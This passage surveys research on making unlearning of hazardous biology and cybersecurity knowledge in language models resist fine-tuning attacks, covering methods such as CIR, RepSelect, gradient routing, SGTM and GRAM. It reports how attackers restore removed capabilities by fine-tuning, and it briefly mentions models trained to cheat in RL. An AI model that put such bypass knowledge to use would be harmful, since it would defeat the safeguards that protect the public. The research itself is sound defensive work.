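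TamperBench's results show how much a defence's apparent strength can depend on the attacks its developers chose to run. They don't show how quickly deleted knowledge returns, because the benchmark mainly tests whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, and the models may have had the dangerous knowledge all along.

Kuo and colleagues found in May 2026 that an attacker could bypass both TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning.

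### What the added cost is worth

Defenders of these methods can reply that no safeguard stops everyone, and that making attacks harder still has value. Rosati and colleagues accept this where there is no determined adversary. A user who fine-tunes a model for some harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards by accident, and resistant weights make that less likely. Making attacks harder may also deter people with little skill or money, but Rosati and colleagues do not think it would stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

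How useful these defences are depends on how much work they add for an attacker, and so far the measured amounts are small. Casper and colleagues, in a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, the fastest attack on TAR took 66 steps, compared with 23 for RMU. Even at a full minute per step, TAR would have delayed the attacker by only 43 minutes more than RMU.

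SpecDef makes relearning harder in a different way, by forcing the attacker to train a larger model. Rosati and colleagues tested it on a language model with 360 million weights. Undoing the strongest version they tried raised the memory needed from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Similar increases on a very large model could put the attack beyond a hobbyist's budget, but the altered weights can spread once a single attacker succeeds.

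## Removing only what is specific to the knowledge

Many changes could make a model less likely to finish "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It could lose the fact itself, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital" or the ability to predict what kind of word follows "is". Ordinary unlearning lowers the probability in all of these ways at once, and most of the mechanisms involved also support harmless knowledge.

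Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, estimated the overlap in a language model with a billion weights by using cosine similarity to compare the weight update that would unlearn the Paris fact with the updates for other facts. The update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84% similar, while updates for facts about what water, salt or diamond contains were 7 to 10% similar. The update for the German version of the Paris sentence was 54% similar, but the update for the Russian version was only 16% similar, so a model could lose a fact in English and keep most of it in Russian.

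These figures suggest why forgetting is so easy to reverse, although they compare single updates and do not measure how much knowledge a model loses. If unlearning suppresses knowledge about Paris mainly by damaging something that knowledge about Madrid also needs, later training on Madrid will repair the damage and restore the knowledge about Paris. This would explain how the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied could recover forgotten pictures from retain data alone.

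Sondej and Yang looked for the same pattern in 50 unlearning runs on WMDP questions, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. For each run, they recorded the model's accuracy when its loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%. The attack never restored accuracy above that level, so the forgetting that came before any real damage lasted, while later forgetting was usually reversed. They chose the 0.1% limit by trial and error as the highest at which the pattern held, so it may differ for other models. Deeb and Roger had allowed 5%, and they could reverse every unlearning method they tried on knowledge from pretraining.

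### Blocking updates that harm other knowledge

Most unlearning methods damage shared knowledge and then try to repair it by training on retain data. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to avoid the damage instead. For each weight, MUDMAN compares the gradient of the unlearning loss with the gradient of the retain loss. It updates the weight only if the two have the same sign, because a small step that lowers the unlearning loss then also lowers the retain loss.

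```
unlearning gradient     0.6   -0.3    0.2   -0.5
retain gradient         0.1    0.2    0.4   -0.1
gradient MUDMAN uses    0.6    0      0.2   -0.5
```

One batch of retain data gives a noisy estimate, so MUDMAN takes the signs from a running average over many batches. It also divides the unlearning gradient by its overall length, because the gradient shrinks late in training, which would otherwise slow unlearning.

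The third component is meta-learning, which TAR also uses. MUDMAN fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget data, calculates the unlearning gradient in that copy and applies it to the original. The researchers guess that once a capability stops affecting the output, they can no longer use the gradient to locate the weights that carry it. Fine-tuning the copy makes the capability active again, so unlearning can continue.

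The researchers tested MUDMAN on three models ranging from 14 million to about a billion weights, trying to remove either the ability to write Python or knowledge of molecular biology. After the models were fine-tuned on the forget data again, MUDMAN did 40% better than a simplified version of TAR. The sign rule accounted for most of the improvement.

The biology result was less impressive in absolute terms. A model with no unlearning scored 43.5% on WMDP biosecurity questions after the same fine-tuning. A reader of the researchers' post *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* found the WMDP results surprisingly weak, and one of the researchers agreed that the drop in accuracy was underwhelming. The researcher thought this was because the method was still not selective enough and the biology texts overlapped little with the WMDP questions.

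The post also lists what failed in hundreds of small experiments. The researchers tried zeroing neurons that were active on the forget data and inactive on the retain data, editing weights directly, and arranging the weights so that relearning would produce almost no gradient. Nearly all the methods made the model bad at the forgotten task, but fine-tuning usually restored its performance almost immediately. Zeroing individual weights worked much better than zeroing neurons.

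### Projecting out the common directions

The sign rule misses some of the damage because the retain examples never show exactly which weights other knowledge depends on. Sondej and Yang noticed that the damage runs along whole rows and columns of a weight table, because each training update multiplies a list of activations by a list of gradients. They unlearned the Paris fact, using the Rome fact to predict what else would be damaged, and then compared the damage to the Madrid fact with the intended effect on a reworded Paris sentence. The damage was 33% as large as the intended effect when they blocked individual weights, and 5% as large when they blocked whole rows and columns.

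A row or column corresponds to one number in the activations or gradients, and with superposition one number helps to represent several things. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) therefore removes directions instead. It finds them by principal component analysis, which lists the directions along which a set of vectors varies, from most to least. CIR assumes that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to any single fact. If v₁ to vₖ are the common directions, each of length 1, it replaces the activations a with:

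a′ = a − (a·v₁)v₁ − … − (a·vₖ)vₖ

In practice, CIR first removes the average activation, then removes 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. It multiplies what remains of each to get the update.

For example, a neuron with two inputs might receive activations of (5, 3) from the Paris sentence and (4, 3) from the Madrid sentence, with a common direction of (0.8, 0.6). The Paris activations have a component of 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.8 along the common direction. Projecting it out leaves (5, 3) − 5.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48). The Madrid activations lie entirely along the common direction, so the same projection would reduce them to zero.

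An ordinary update moves the neuron's weights along (5, 3), and a projected update moves them along (0.36, −0.48). The table shows what happens if each update lowers the neuron's response to Paris by 0.34 and someone then trains on Madrid until the neuron's response to Madrid is back to normal.

| | Ordinary update | Projected update |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weights | (−0.05, −0.03) | (−0.34, 0.45) |
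| Response to Madrid | −0.29 | 0 |
| Response to Paris | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Response to Paris after training on Madrid | −0.004 | −0.34 |

After the ordinary update, training on Madrid alone undoes almost all the forgetting. The projected update leaves Madrid intact, so training on Madrid doesn't restore Paris. But the projected update has to move the weights 9.7 times as far, which matches the amplification given by Samanta and colleagues' formula for two features at this angle. In this example, the projected update also doesn't protect against an attacker who trains on Paris itself.

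Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with the held-out-facts test. They combined it with a loss called MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward layers until their outputs on forget data no longer point the same way as before. They stopped once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let it rise by 3% for rival methods. After the attack, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best rival on biosecurity and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. The conference abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* gives ratios of 30 and 6 instead. These ratios mean little, because a ratio of 80 is possible only if the best rival lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

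Some of the remaining recovery may have come from better guessing, such as picking the longest option. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven. The results also rest on few questions.

### Whether minor components make unlearning last

Xiao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why changes along common directions are easy to reverse. Using a simplified model of training, they estimate how much of an unlearning change an attacker reverses along one direction:

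share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along a prominent direction, it reverses only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance in the same number of steps. Xiao and colleagues call these low-variance directions minor components.

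By this formula, an attacker who trained for 100 times as many steps would reverse 95% there too. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited training would not reliably rebuild the minor components, because different examples push them in different ways that average out.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the prominent directions from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss. CIR removes them later, from the update. Xiao and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the percentage of held-out questions the model answered correctly after unlearning, then after retraining on other questions. The last column gives the MMLU score after the biosecurity edit. The original model scored 65.1.

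| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Years of events | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 | 58.7 |
| with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 | 60.3 |
| with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 64.8 |
| with both | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 | 64.5 |

CIR accounts for most of the reduction in the score after retraining. MCU alone lowers it by only one to four points, but helps more when CIR also filters the updates. The choice and number of directions MCU removes also matter. When Xiao and colleagues kept CIR but had MCU remove random directions instead of the prominent ones, the scores after retraining were 37.6% for cybersecurity and 29.7% for biosecurity, no better than with CIR alone. Removing only two prominent directions gave a biosecurity score of 36.7%, compared with 24.3% for four.

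These tests all train the model on some facts and evaluate it on others. CIR and MCU are designed to change whatever is specific to each fact, which is close to the case Deeb and Roger warned their test could miss. Fine-tuning both the model and a reference model on the deleted facts themselves would be a better way to tell whether those facts are gone.

### RepSelect

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compared where attacks and edits change the weights. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they ranked the directions by how much they varied on biosecurity text. Within the directions they analysed, the 50 that varied most accounted for 34% of the change made by a fine-tuning attack, 33 to 41% of the changes made by earlier unlearning methods, and only about 6% of those made by RepSelect, their successor to CIR.

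RepSelect first fine-tunes a small temporary add-on to the model so that the unwanted behaviour shows clearly. It then adds up the gradients over all the forget data and shrinks the 512 strongest directions in the total, with stronger directions shrunk more. Finally, it changes the weights in a single step. The whole process takes 5 to 20 minutes.

The table shows the average probability, as a percentage, that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answers to held-out biosecurity questions.

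| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and trained only in the less prominent directions reached 2.7%, which was less than ordinary fine-tuning reached. NPO combined with SAM ended at 15.6% after fine-tuning on other hazardous facts.

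NPO had removed almost none of the knowledge before the attack, so the table is little help in judging how well its forgetting lasts. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had shifted the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. When they allowed 30 times as much shift, all the earlier methods still ended above 11% after fine-tuning. RepSelect fell to 0.5%, but the model's MMLU accuracy dropped from about 71% to 49%.

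There is also no reference model without the knowledge to compare these probabilities with, and a very low probability could mean that the edit steers the model away from the answers.

### Choosing components by interpretability

The methods so far find directions statistically, without working out how the model retrieves a fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) builds on earlier research into how language models recall which sport an athlete plays. Some feed-forward layers add the sport to the activations soon after the model reads the athlete's name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

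Developers often choose what to edit by causal tracing, which measures how much each component affects the output. Guo and colleagues expected this method to favour the extraction components. Editing those would leave the sport in the activations, so the model could still retrieve it another way. To find the lookup layers instead, they trained probes on the activations after each layer and chose the layers over which probe accuracy in predicting the sport rose quickly.

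They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen components. As an attack, they retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when causal tracing had chosen the components, and about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. Before this retraining, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost every time in the causal-tracing models, and much less often in the models with edited lookup layers.

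Better localisation therefore made removal more durable in this experiment, but the relearning evidence comes from only one of their tasks. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half of the players taught the model to answer "basketball" for the rest, so the test could not show what knowledge remained in the weights. With a set of assorted facts, retraining recovered nothing, whichever components they had edited.

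Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, cite earlier studies in which unlearning and editing worked no better when aimed at the components that localisation methods had picked. Nobody knows where a model really stores a fact, so nobody can check whether a method picked the right components. The researchers got around this by planting the facts themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the phone numbers, birthplaces and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

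The best current unlearning methods stopped the models from giving details about the people to be forgotten, but they mostly changed weights that didn't store those details, and attacks brought the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient method to the weights that stored them, it erased the details and resisted the same attacks. Precise localisation can therefore make even a crude method durable. But the researchers had stored information about the forgotten and retained people in separate weights, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do.

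### Whether there is a clean boundary

Dangerous and harmless knowledge may overlap too much for any method to separate them. If the Paris sentence in the two-input example had activations of (8, 6), they would lie along the common direction. Projection would leave (0, 0), and no change to the neuron's weights could lower its response to Paris without also lowering its response to Madrid.

Individual facts are often easier to separate than that. On biosecurity text, RepSelect's prominent directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", while one of the minor directions responded most to sentences about a laboratory system for one strain of rotavirus. A developer could remove specific knowledge of this kind and keep the model's general knowledge of virology. But someone who found the missing details elsewhere might still get the model's help in using them.

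Even the minor directions are not exclusive to hazardous facts. The last hundred of the 400 directions analysed accounted for 5.0% of the variation in activations on the hazardous text and 3.6% on ordinary biology text. The ten most prominent directions accounted for 19% and 4.5%, so by this measure they are more characteristic of the hazardous text, and the advantage of the minor directions is that changing them does less harm. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a version of RepSelect that ranks directions by their importance to the retain data, which fits this reading.

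The harm to general knowledge seems small. RepSelect's biosecurity edit lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.0 to 63.8%, and the model lost 0.3 points after CIR in Xiao and colleagues' test. But the MMLU average can hide the losses that matter most, as it did with RMU and virology. MUDMAN's developers left questions about biology and health out of their MMLU check. RepSelect's developers made the closest check on neighbouring knowledge by having the edited model continue passages of ordinary biology text. The overlap with the real continuations fell only from 31.3 to 30.8%, but a model can continue such passages plausibly without knowing much virology.

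The approach also needs a precise list of what to remove. Sondej and Yang worked with a few hundred facts and expect that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would take orders of magnitude more. Existing collections of hazardous text consist mostly of harmless sentences, and unlearning those damages the model needlessly. Experts would have to write better collections, and publishing them would be dangerous.

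Tendencies such as cruelty or flattery are even harder to remove, because they appear in many kinds of text and CIR would treat them as common directions and leave them in place. RepSelect lowered the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token of harmful answers about animal abuse from 15.6% to 12.8%, and fine-tuning raised it to 17.8%. That was still about 13% below the original model's probability after the same fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token leaves a 50-token answer with only 0.1% of its original probability. This applies to one exact wording, though, and a model can express the same harmful advice in many ways.

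In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt to distinguish what to remove from what to keep. They trained the model until a classifier could no longer tell its activations on the two kinds of continuation apart. They report that this method resisted relearning better than earlier ones in attacks that used either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The largest model they used had 2 billion weights.

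## Training a model with a removable part

In ordinary pretraining, every example can change every weight, so a developer who later wants to delete a capability has to search for where the model stores it. A developer who knows before training which capability to delete can instead choose where the model will store it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this. The developer chooses which parts of the network each kind of training data may change, trains the model on all the data, and then deletes the part that learned from the forget data.

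### Gradient routing

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which uses the error to compute a gradient for every weight. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass, where it multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask that depends on the data. The mask is usually 1, which lets the gradient through, or 0, which blocks it.

Suppose a model's answer to a biology question is the sum of two weights, a and b. Both start at 0, and the correct answer is 1. Ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. If the developer then sets b to 0, the answer falls to 0.5, so half of what the model learned is still in a. If the developer had blocked the gradient to a on biology examples, training would have ended at a = 0 and b = 1, and setting b to 0 would have removed everything the model learned.

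Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder that was given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by default, since a network trained on only one of the two sets learned an encoding that also worked well for the other.

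For language models, they used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On forget data, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero.
3. Delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune on retain data to repair the damage.

They tested it on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When every forget story was labeled, a model trained without those stories resisted relearning best, and the routed model did about as well as one edited with RMU. When some labels were missing, the routed model resisted it best. But the routed model was worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and it got worse as they routed more data.

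Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on biosecurity papers from WMDP by 1.69, and raised it even more, by 1.94, on ordinary web text. After a short repair and retraining on two of the biosecurity papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biosecurity and 0.03 above it on web text. The increase on biosecurity was almost as large when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. However, retraining on only two papers is a very weak attempt to recover the capability.

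### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering*, published by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues in December 2025, presented an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. SGTM reserves a small part of every block for the forget data. In the main experiments, this part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 feed-forward neurons.

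The developer sorts the training data into three groups, each with its own rule. A classifier labels examples as forget data or retain data when it is confident, and the rest stay unlabelled.

| Training data | Forward pass uses | Backward pass updates |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data | The whole network | The dedicated part only |
| Retain data | Everything except the dedicated part, which is temporarily zero | Everything except the dedicated part |
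| Unlabelled data | The whole network | The whole network |

When training on a biology article, the model can therefore use its general knowledge of English to predict the next word, but only the dedicated part learns from the mistakes. The rule for retain data trains the rest of the network to work alone, which prepares it for the deletion. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the dedicated part to zero.

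The 2024 method blocked gradients at the activations, which changed the gradients that reached earlier layers and so disrupted training. It also let forget data change some weights outside the dedicated part, including the second table of weights in each feed-forward layer. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the ones for weights that a given training example must not change.

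### Absorption

A developer who can label the forget data could simply leave it out of training. The case for training on it rests on the examples that the labels miss. Those examples teach a filtered model the unwanted capability directly. In a routed model, much of what they teach can end up in the dedicated part even though no mask sends it there, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that it works as follows:

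1. Training on labelled forget data builds useful features in the dedicated part.
2. Those features also help the model to predict similar unlabelled text, so its error on that text is smaller.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same thing.

In the two-weight example, suppose labelled biology has already brought b to 0.8 while a is still 0. The error on an unlabelled biology example is then 0.2. Training on it changes both weights equally, giving a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so zeroing b leaves 0.1. A filtered model has no b, so the same example would bring a to 1. The order matters because an unlabelled example that came first would have brought both weights to 0.5.

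Some direct evidence for absorption comes from a model with 303 million weights, in which Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the activations. The tokens that ended up most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". DEMix, an older design with a separate expert for each kind of text, showed no absorption. Only one of its experts per layer takes part in each forward pass, so unlabelled forget stories never reached the expert that could have absorbed them.

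Shilov and colleagues looked for the effect in the gradients. They trained a model on English and Spanish children's stories with Spanish as the forget data, then ran new stories through it with no masks. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the dedicated part, relative to the size of its weights, than English stories did. This fits the theory, but the rest of the network received gradients of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size, and leave that to later work.

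### Measuring leakage

Forget-data knowledge that ends up outside the dedicated part is leakage. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues ask how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to become as good at Spanish as the SGTM model is after zeroing:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training

The researchers trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each one's loss on Spanish. Then they trained an SGTM model with 64 million weights, leaving a fifth of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the removable part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. A model trained on filtered data would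 have a leakage of 100% by definition if the filter missed the same stories.

Leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million weights to 64 million.

These figures may be too low. The measure uses the model's loss right after zeroing, so it misses any knowledge that remains in the other weights but doesn't show in the output without the dedicated part. Zeroing can also make the probabilities of some tokens so low that the loss is misleadingly high. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by training one offset per token after the deletion, but not in the leakage measurements.

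They also chose the unlabelled stories at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual forget data, and a dedicated part trained on typical examples may absorb less from it.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

The larger test trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled the articles, and those labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million. Many articles on other subjects contain some biology, so the labels were imperfect even without deliberate errors.

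Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given level of performance on general topics.

To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

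| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models are the baseline. An attacker who started from the RMU model had a head start of 79 million tokens over one who started from the strictly filtered model. An attacker who started from the SGTM model had no head start, and would have needed about two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained.

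General damage could also explain the SGTM model's slow relearning, since it was slightly worse than the filtered models on general topics. To test this, Shilov and colleagues ran the same attack on versions of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when their general performance was about as poor as SGTM's. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, so general damage does not account for the result. But its loss on biology fell faster at the start, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

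They also checked whether a few extremely improbable words explained the high average loss on biology, and found that the loss had instead risen moderately across many words.

Shilov and colleagues measure the drop in performance by calculating how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. On general topics, it would need 5 or 6% less (the paper gives both figures). On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it would need 38% less to match SGTM, 7% less to match the weak filter and 67% less to match the strict one. SGTM therefore keeps more of the neighbouring knowledge than strict filtering, but still loses a good deal.

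Before zeroing, the model's penalty on biology was already 85%, which means it did about as well on biology as an ordinary model does after 15% of its training. Zeroing raised the penalty to 99%. Most of the gap therefore existed before the deletion, because the dedicated part was so small that it had learned little biology. A looser version, which had a larger dedicated part and also let biology data update the embeddings and some other shared weights, had a penalty of 30% before zeroing and 88% after. This version is a fairer example of a model losing a capability it had, but the relearning tests used the default version.

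### A module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once in July 2026. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer, next to a larger core:

output = core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + m₃ × nuclear physics(x) + m₄ × Lisp(x)

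Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Lisp, a programming language, stands in for specialised code. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run, so a company could offer virology only to a vetted laboratory. A developer who wanted to publish the weights could delete the modules first.

Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module, and it also updates the core with a probability that the developer sets. Training on general text always updates the core. In some batches of general text, a randomly chosen module is also turned on and updated, so that the core works well whichever modules are on or off.

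Letting virology text update the core makes the model better at the subjects it keeps, but it can also leave knowledge of virology in the core. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off on children's stories with a score called the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model is as good as an ordinary one halfway through its training. When stories on the special topics never updated the core, the ratio was 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.69 on topics whose module was off. When they always did, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89, and fine-tuning raised the 0.89 to 0.97. Roland and colleagues chose to let text on the special topics update the core in 30% of batches for the stories and 50% for their main experiment.

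The next table shows average compute ratios for models with 26 million weights. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices, together called an adapter, to chosen weight matrices in a model. Here the starting model had trained only on general stories, and each special topic had its own adapter.

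| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics left out of their training data, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires ordinary English. GRAM matches them before and after the attack, while the attack almost completely reverses MaxEnt's forgetting. LoRA scores lower on removed topics partly because its model is weaker, as it was also worse at general stories.

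The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The training data was 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. Roland and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the attack's best result. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, but the attack again reversed most of MaxEnt's forgetting.

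They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. That is encouraging, but the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

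The bigger models also recovered less under fine-tuning, but the attack was not equally strong at every size. It always used half a million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. Half a million tokens equalled over a fifth of the smallest model's data on each subject, but about 0.2% of the largest model's. An attacker trying to restore a large model's knowledge of virology would presumably collect more papers.

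### Adapters as an alternative

LoRA is a simpler way to get a removable part. The general model never trains on the labelled forget data and stays frozen while the adapters are trained, so deleting an adapter restores the original weights exactly. In the main experiment, LoRA did about as well as GRAM on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Its results also stayed close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights. A developer with complete labels might reasonably prefer LoRA.

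GRAM did better than LoRA in two situations, one of which was when several modules were on at once. GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same whether the virology module was on alone or with the other three, even though the model had never trained with all four on. LoRA got worse at every subject when all its adapters were on. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine so much better.

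The difference was larger when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data. The filtered model and LoRA's general model trained on the unlabelled half as if it were all general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module on and learning. With the special subjects removed, the compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. Absorption is the likely explanation, though they did not test it directly.

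Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. One obstacle is that the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant could erode the separation. Roland and colleagues did not test whether it does. However, gradient routing has worked in later training at a larger scale. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to remove cheating from models with up to 32 billion weights.

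### Removable parts in image generators

A photograph of a rifle lying on sand teaches an image generator about rifles, but also about sand, shadows and metal. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to confine what the model learns about rifles to a removable part and keep the rest. They split the caption "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" into "An assault rifle", which goes to an unsafe branch of the network, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to a shared branch. Each branch has its own attention weights, and the picture depends on the sum of their outputs. A third branch handles permitted subjects, such as a Chihuahua. After training, the developer removes the unsafe branch.

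In a small demonstration, the generator was trained on thin digits 0 to 4 and on both thin and thick digits 5 to 9. The restricted concepts were the digits 5 to 9. With the unsafe branch removed, the generator could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which were not in its training data, but could not draw 5 to 9.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues then used ImageNet, treating 131 mostly dog-related classes as permitted and the other 869 as restricted. When prompts named a restricted class, a classifier recognised it in 56% of pictures from a model trained on everything and in none from the Pristine model. Reattaching the unsafe branch raised the Pristine model's figure to 62%. When prompts described the object without naming it, the figures were 40% for the full model and 6% for the Pristine one. A model trained on all the pictures, but with the restricted names removed from the captions, still produced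 the described object 30% of the time, so most of the reduction from 40% to 6% comes from the separate branch.

They also trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned pictures from the web. They restricted 11 categories, including firearms, copyrighted characters and famous landmarks, which together appeared in about 38% of the pictures. The quality score measures how well pictures match long, detailed prompts about permitted subjects.

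| Model | Restricted prompts that produced the concept | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 29.06% | 84.21 |
| Pristine, unsafe branch detached | 1.63% | 82.31 |
| Trained on permitted pictures only | 0.11% | 79.30 |

The Pristine model recovers more than half of the quality lost through filtering. It also draws restricted concepts about 15 times as often as the filtered model, so some knowledge of them has leaked into the shared branch. Prompts designed to defeat safeguards succeeded 2 to 4% of the time on the ImageNet version, compared with 23 to 33% for the full model. Sundara Rajan and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, so we don't know how quickly someone with the weights could bring the concepts back.

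### Why this zeroing lasts

SGTM and ConceptPrune both end with a set of weights at zero, and these zeros are equally easy to find and to refill by fine-tuning. The methods differ in the weights that survive. ConceptPrune starts from a finished model in which pictures of churches could change any weight, then uses a score to guess which weights matter most for churches. The surviving weights keep whatever the score missed, like the 0.5 left in weight a in the two-weight example. In SGTM, the labelled forget data never changed the surviving weights, so an attacker has much less to build on. Someone who refills the zeros has to learn the biology from new data, much as they would with a filtered model.

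The lasting part of the removal therefore happens during training, and the zeroing at the end only switches off the one place where the knowledge collected. Deleting the dedicated neurons outright should work just as well. The protection also extends to embeddings, which later edits tend to miss. Suslik and colleagues found that embeddings can still carry a concept after other methods have erased it, but in SGTM's default version, training on the labelled biology articles never updated the embeddings.

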